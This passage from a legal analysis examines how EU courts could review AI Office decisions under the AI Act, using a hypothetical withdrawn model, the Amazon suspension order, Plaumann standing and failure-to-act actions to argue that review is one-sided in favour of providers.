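- A suspension could delay the law's protection of users for years. The Commission had not claimed that this would defeat the law's aims permanently, but the delay itself counted.
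- Other very large platforms had to publish their archives, so exempting Amazon would have distorted competition.

The first two reasons, about how much Amazon stood to lose, are quite convincing. The third is easier for the Commission to reuse in other cases, because almost any suspension delays a law's aims. The order soon influenced other disputes. In a later platform case, published by BAILII, the President of the General Court asked both sides what the order implied for that case.

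The General Court dismissed Amazon's main action in November 2025, but the suspension had kept the archive private for about seven months after the duty would otherwise have begun. Seven months could be most of an AI model's commercial life, so a provider could benefit from a suspension even if it later lost it.

### What this suggests for a withdrawn model

Halden would have two advantages over Amazon. Annulling the withdrawal in 2029 would help little, because few customers would still want a model from 2026. A suspension would also put Halden back on equal terms with competitors whose models had stayed on sale, instead of giving it an exemption they lacked.

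Urgency would be harder to show. Halden could estimate its lost sales from its accounts, and under the Amazon order, doubts about winning damages later do not make such a financial loss irreparable. Those doubts are reasonable, since Artegodan, one of the makers of the slimming pills, won the annulment of the withdrawal but later lost its claim for damages. An unlawful decision gives a right to damages only if the breach is sufficiently serious.

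Halden could instead argue that customers would rebuild their software around a competitor's model and never return. Amazon made a similar argument about its sellers, so Halden would need evidence, such as figures on how often customers return after switching. A small company with only one model could more easily argue that a withdrawal would bankrupt it, while the largest providers, which may have the most dangerous models, would find this hardest to argue.

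The greatest obstacle would be public safety. If the transparency of advertising outweighed Amazon's business secrets, the risk of an attack on hospitals would probably outweigh Halden's sales. The Amazon order cites the 1996 refusal to suspend the EU's ban on British beef exports. It also cites a 2001 order against Cambridge Healthcare Supplies, another of the slimming-pill companies. That company lost its suspension but won the main case the following year.

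Halden would have a better chance if it asked only to serve vetted customers until the judgment. That would limit the danger while preserving some of the model's value. A judge could allow this much, just as the President of the General Court treated compiling Amazon's archive separately from publishing it.

### When the AI Office accepts a finding

If the AI Office instead accepts Halden's finding, others who consider the model dangerous may have no decision to challenge, because the Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a finding. If the Commission did address a decision to Halden, Article 263 allows other private parties to challenge it only if it is of "direct and individual concern" to them.

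The Court of Justice interpreted "individual concern" narrowly in *Plaumann*, a 1963 case brought by an importer of clementines. A decision must affect applicants because of something that sets them apart from everyone else, much as if the Commission had addressed the decision to them. Plaumann's challenge failed because anyone could import clementines, and a challenge by an ordinary citizen whom hackers might attack would fail too.

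A rival of Halden's would have a slightly better chance. In merger cases, competitors can sue if they took an active part in the procedure and the decision seriously affects their market position. But the rival would have no formal procedure to take part in unless the Commission opened one.

Companies that build products on the model have the best chance of getting a dispute to court. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that anyone can use the European Commission's complaint tool, but the Commission's implementing regulation gives these downstream companies an extra right. If a downstream company's complaint leads to proceedings for a fine, the company can give its views before the Commission closes them. It could then argue that it may challenge the decision to close them, as complainants can in competition law. It doesn't have this right if the Commission never opens proceedings.

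Environmental law lets campaign groups ask the Commission to review certain decisions and then sue over its answer, as Pesticide Action Network Europe did in its case about cypermethrin. The AI Act has no equivalent. Groups can sometimes join a case that somebody else has started, as Free Software Foundation Europe did to support the Commission against Apple. They can therefore help defend a strict decision but can't start a case against a lenient one.

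Governments, the Council and the European Parliament need not show individual concern. *EU lawmakers eye legal fight if AI models code of practice misaligns* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the MEP Brando Benifei said Parliament might take the Commission to court if the Code contradicted the Act. Parliament could also challenge a lenient decision about a model, but only if one had been made.

National courts offer an indirect route, because they can refer questions about the meaning of EU law to the Court of Justice. The Bulgarian data breach case reached that court through a claim for damages. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) identifies two referrals that cite the AI Act, but both concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain AI-assisted decisions. The victim of an attack could ask a national court whether Halden had breached Article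 55, but that would not directly test the Commission's decision to do nothing.

### Suing the Commission for doing nothing

Article 265 of the treaty allows an action for failure to act. The complainant must first call on the Commission to act. If the Commission has not stated its position after two months, the complainant has another two months to sue. Only 21 of the General Court's 989 new cases in 2025 were actions of this kind.

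This route has two main weaknesses. The Commission can usually end the case by replying that it won't act, and the complainant must then show that it has the right to challenge that reply. The complainant must also identify a duty that the Commission has failed to perform, and Article 93 provides only that the Commission "may" request measures. Sweden won a case of this kind in 2015, but the law in that case set a date by which the Commission had to adopt criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The AI Act sets no date for acting against a dangerous model.

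### A one-sided check

Court review is therefore largely one-sided. A provider can always challenge an order to withdraw its model, while people who think the Commission has been too lenient usually can't get a ruling. Officials who are unsure about a model know they may lose in court if they issue an order but probably won't if they do nothing. Most cases will also come from providers, so judges will mostly hear arguments that the Commission went too far. This favours the provider's judgment, because even an unreasonable finding stands if the AI Office doesn't act.

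Merger law is more balanced. The Commission must decide whether to approve each merger that companies notify to it, so rivals can challenge an approval in court. In 2006 Impala, an association of independent music companies, persuaded the Court of First Instance to annul the approval of the merger between the music businesses of Sony and Bertelsmann. The Court of Justice later set that judgment aside, but the Commission still had to defend its approval in court.

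Despite the imbalance, providers are not necessarily well protected. Halden can get a strict order reviewed, but the review may come too late for it to sell the model. Politicians can also press the Commission to be stricter. According to 高, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

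If the Commission published its reasons whenever it accepted a finding, outsiders could criticise them. Publication would not give anyone the right to sue, because reasons that impose no duty probably have no binding effect. The legislator could give campaign groups and downstream companies a right to request a review, as environmental law does for campaign groups. Rivals might try to misuse that right through groups they fund, but a challenge alone would not take Halden's model off the market.
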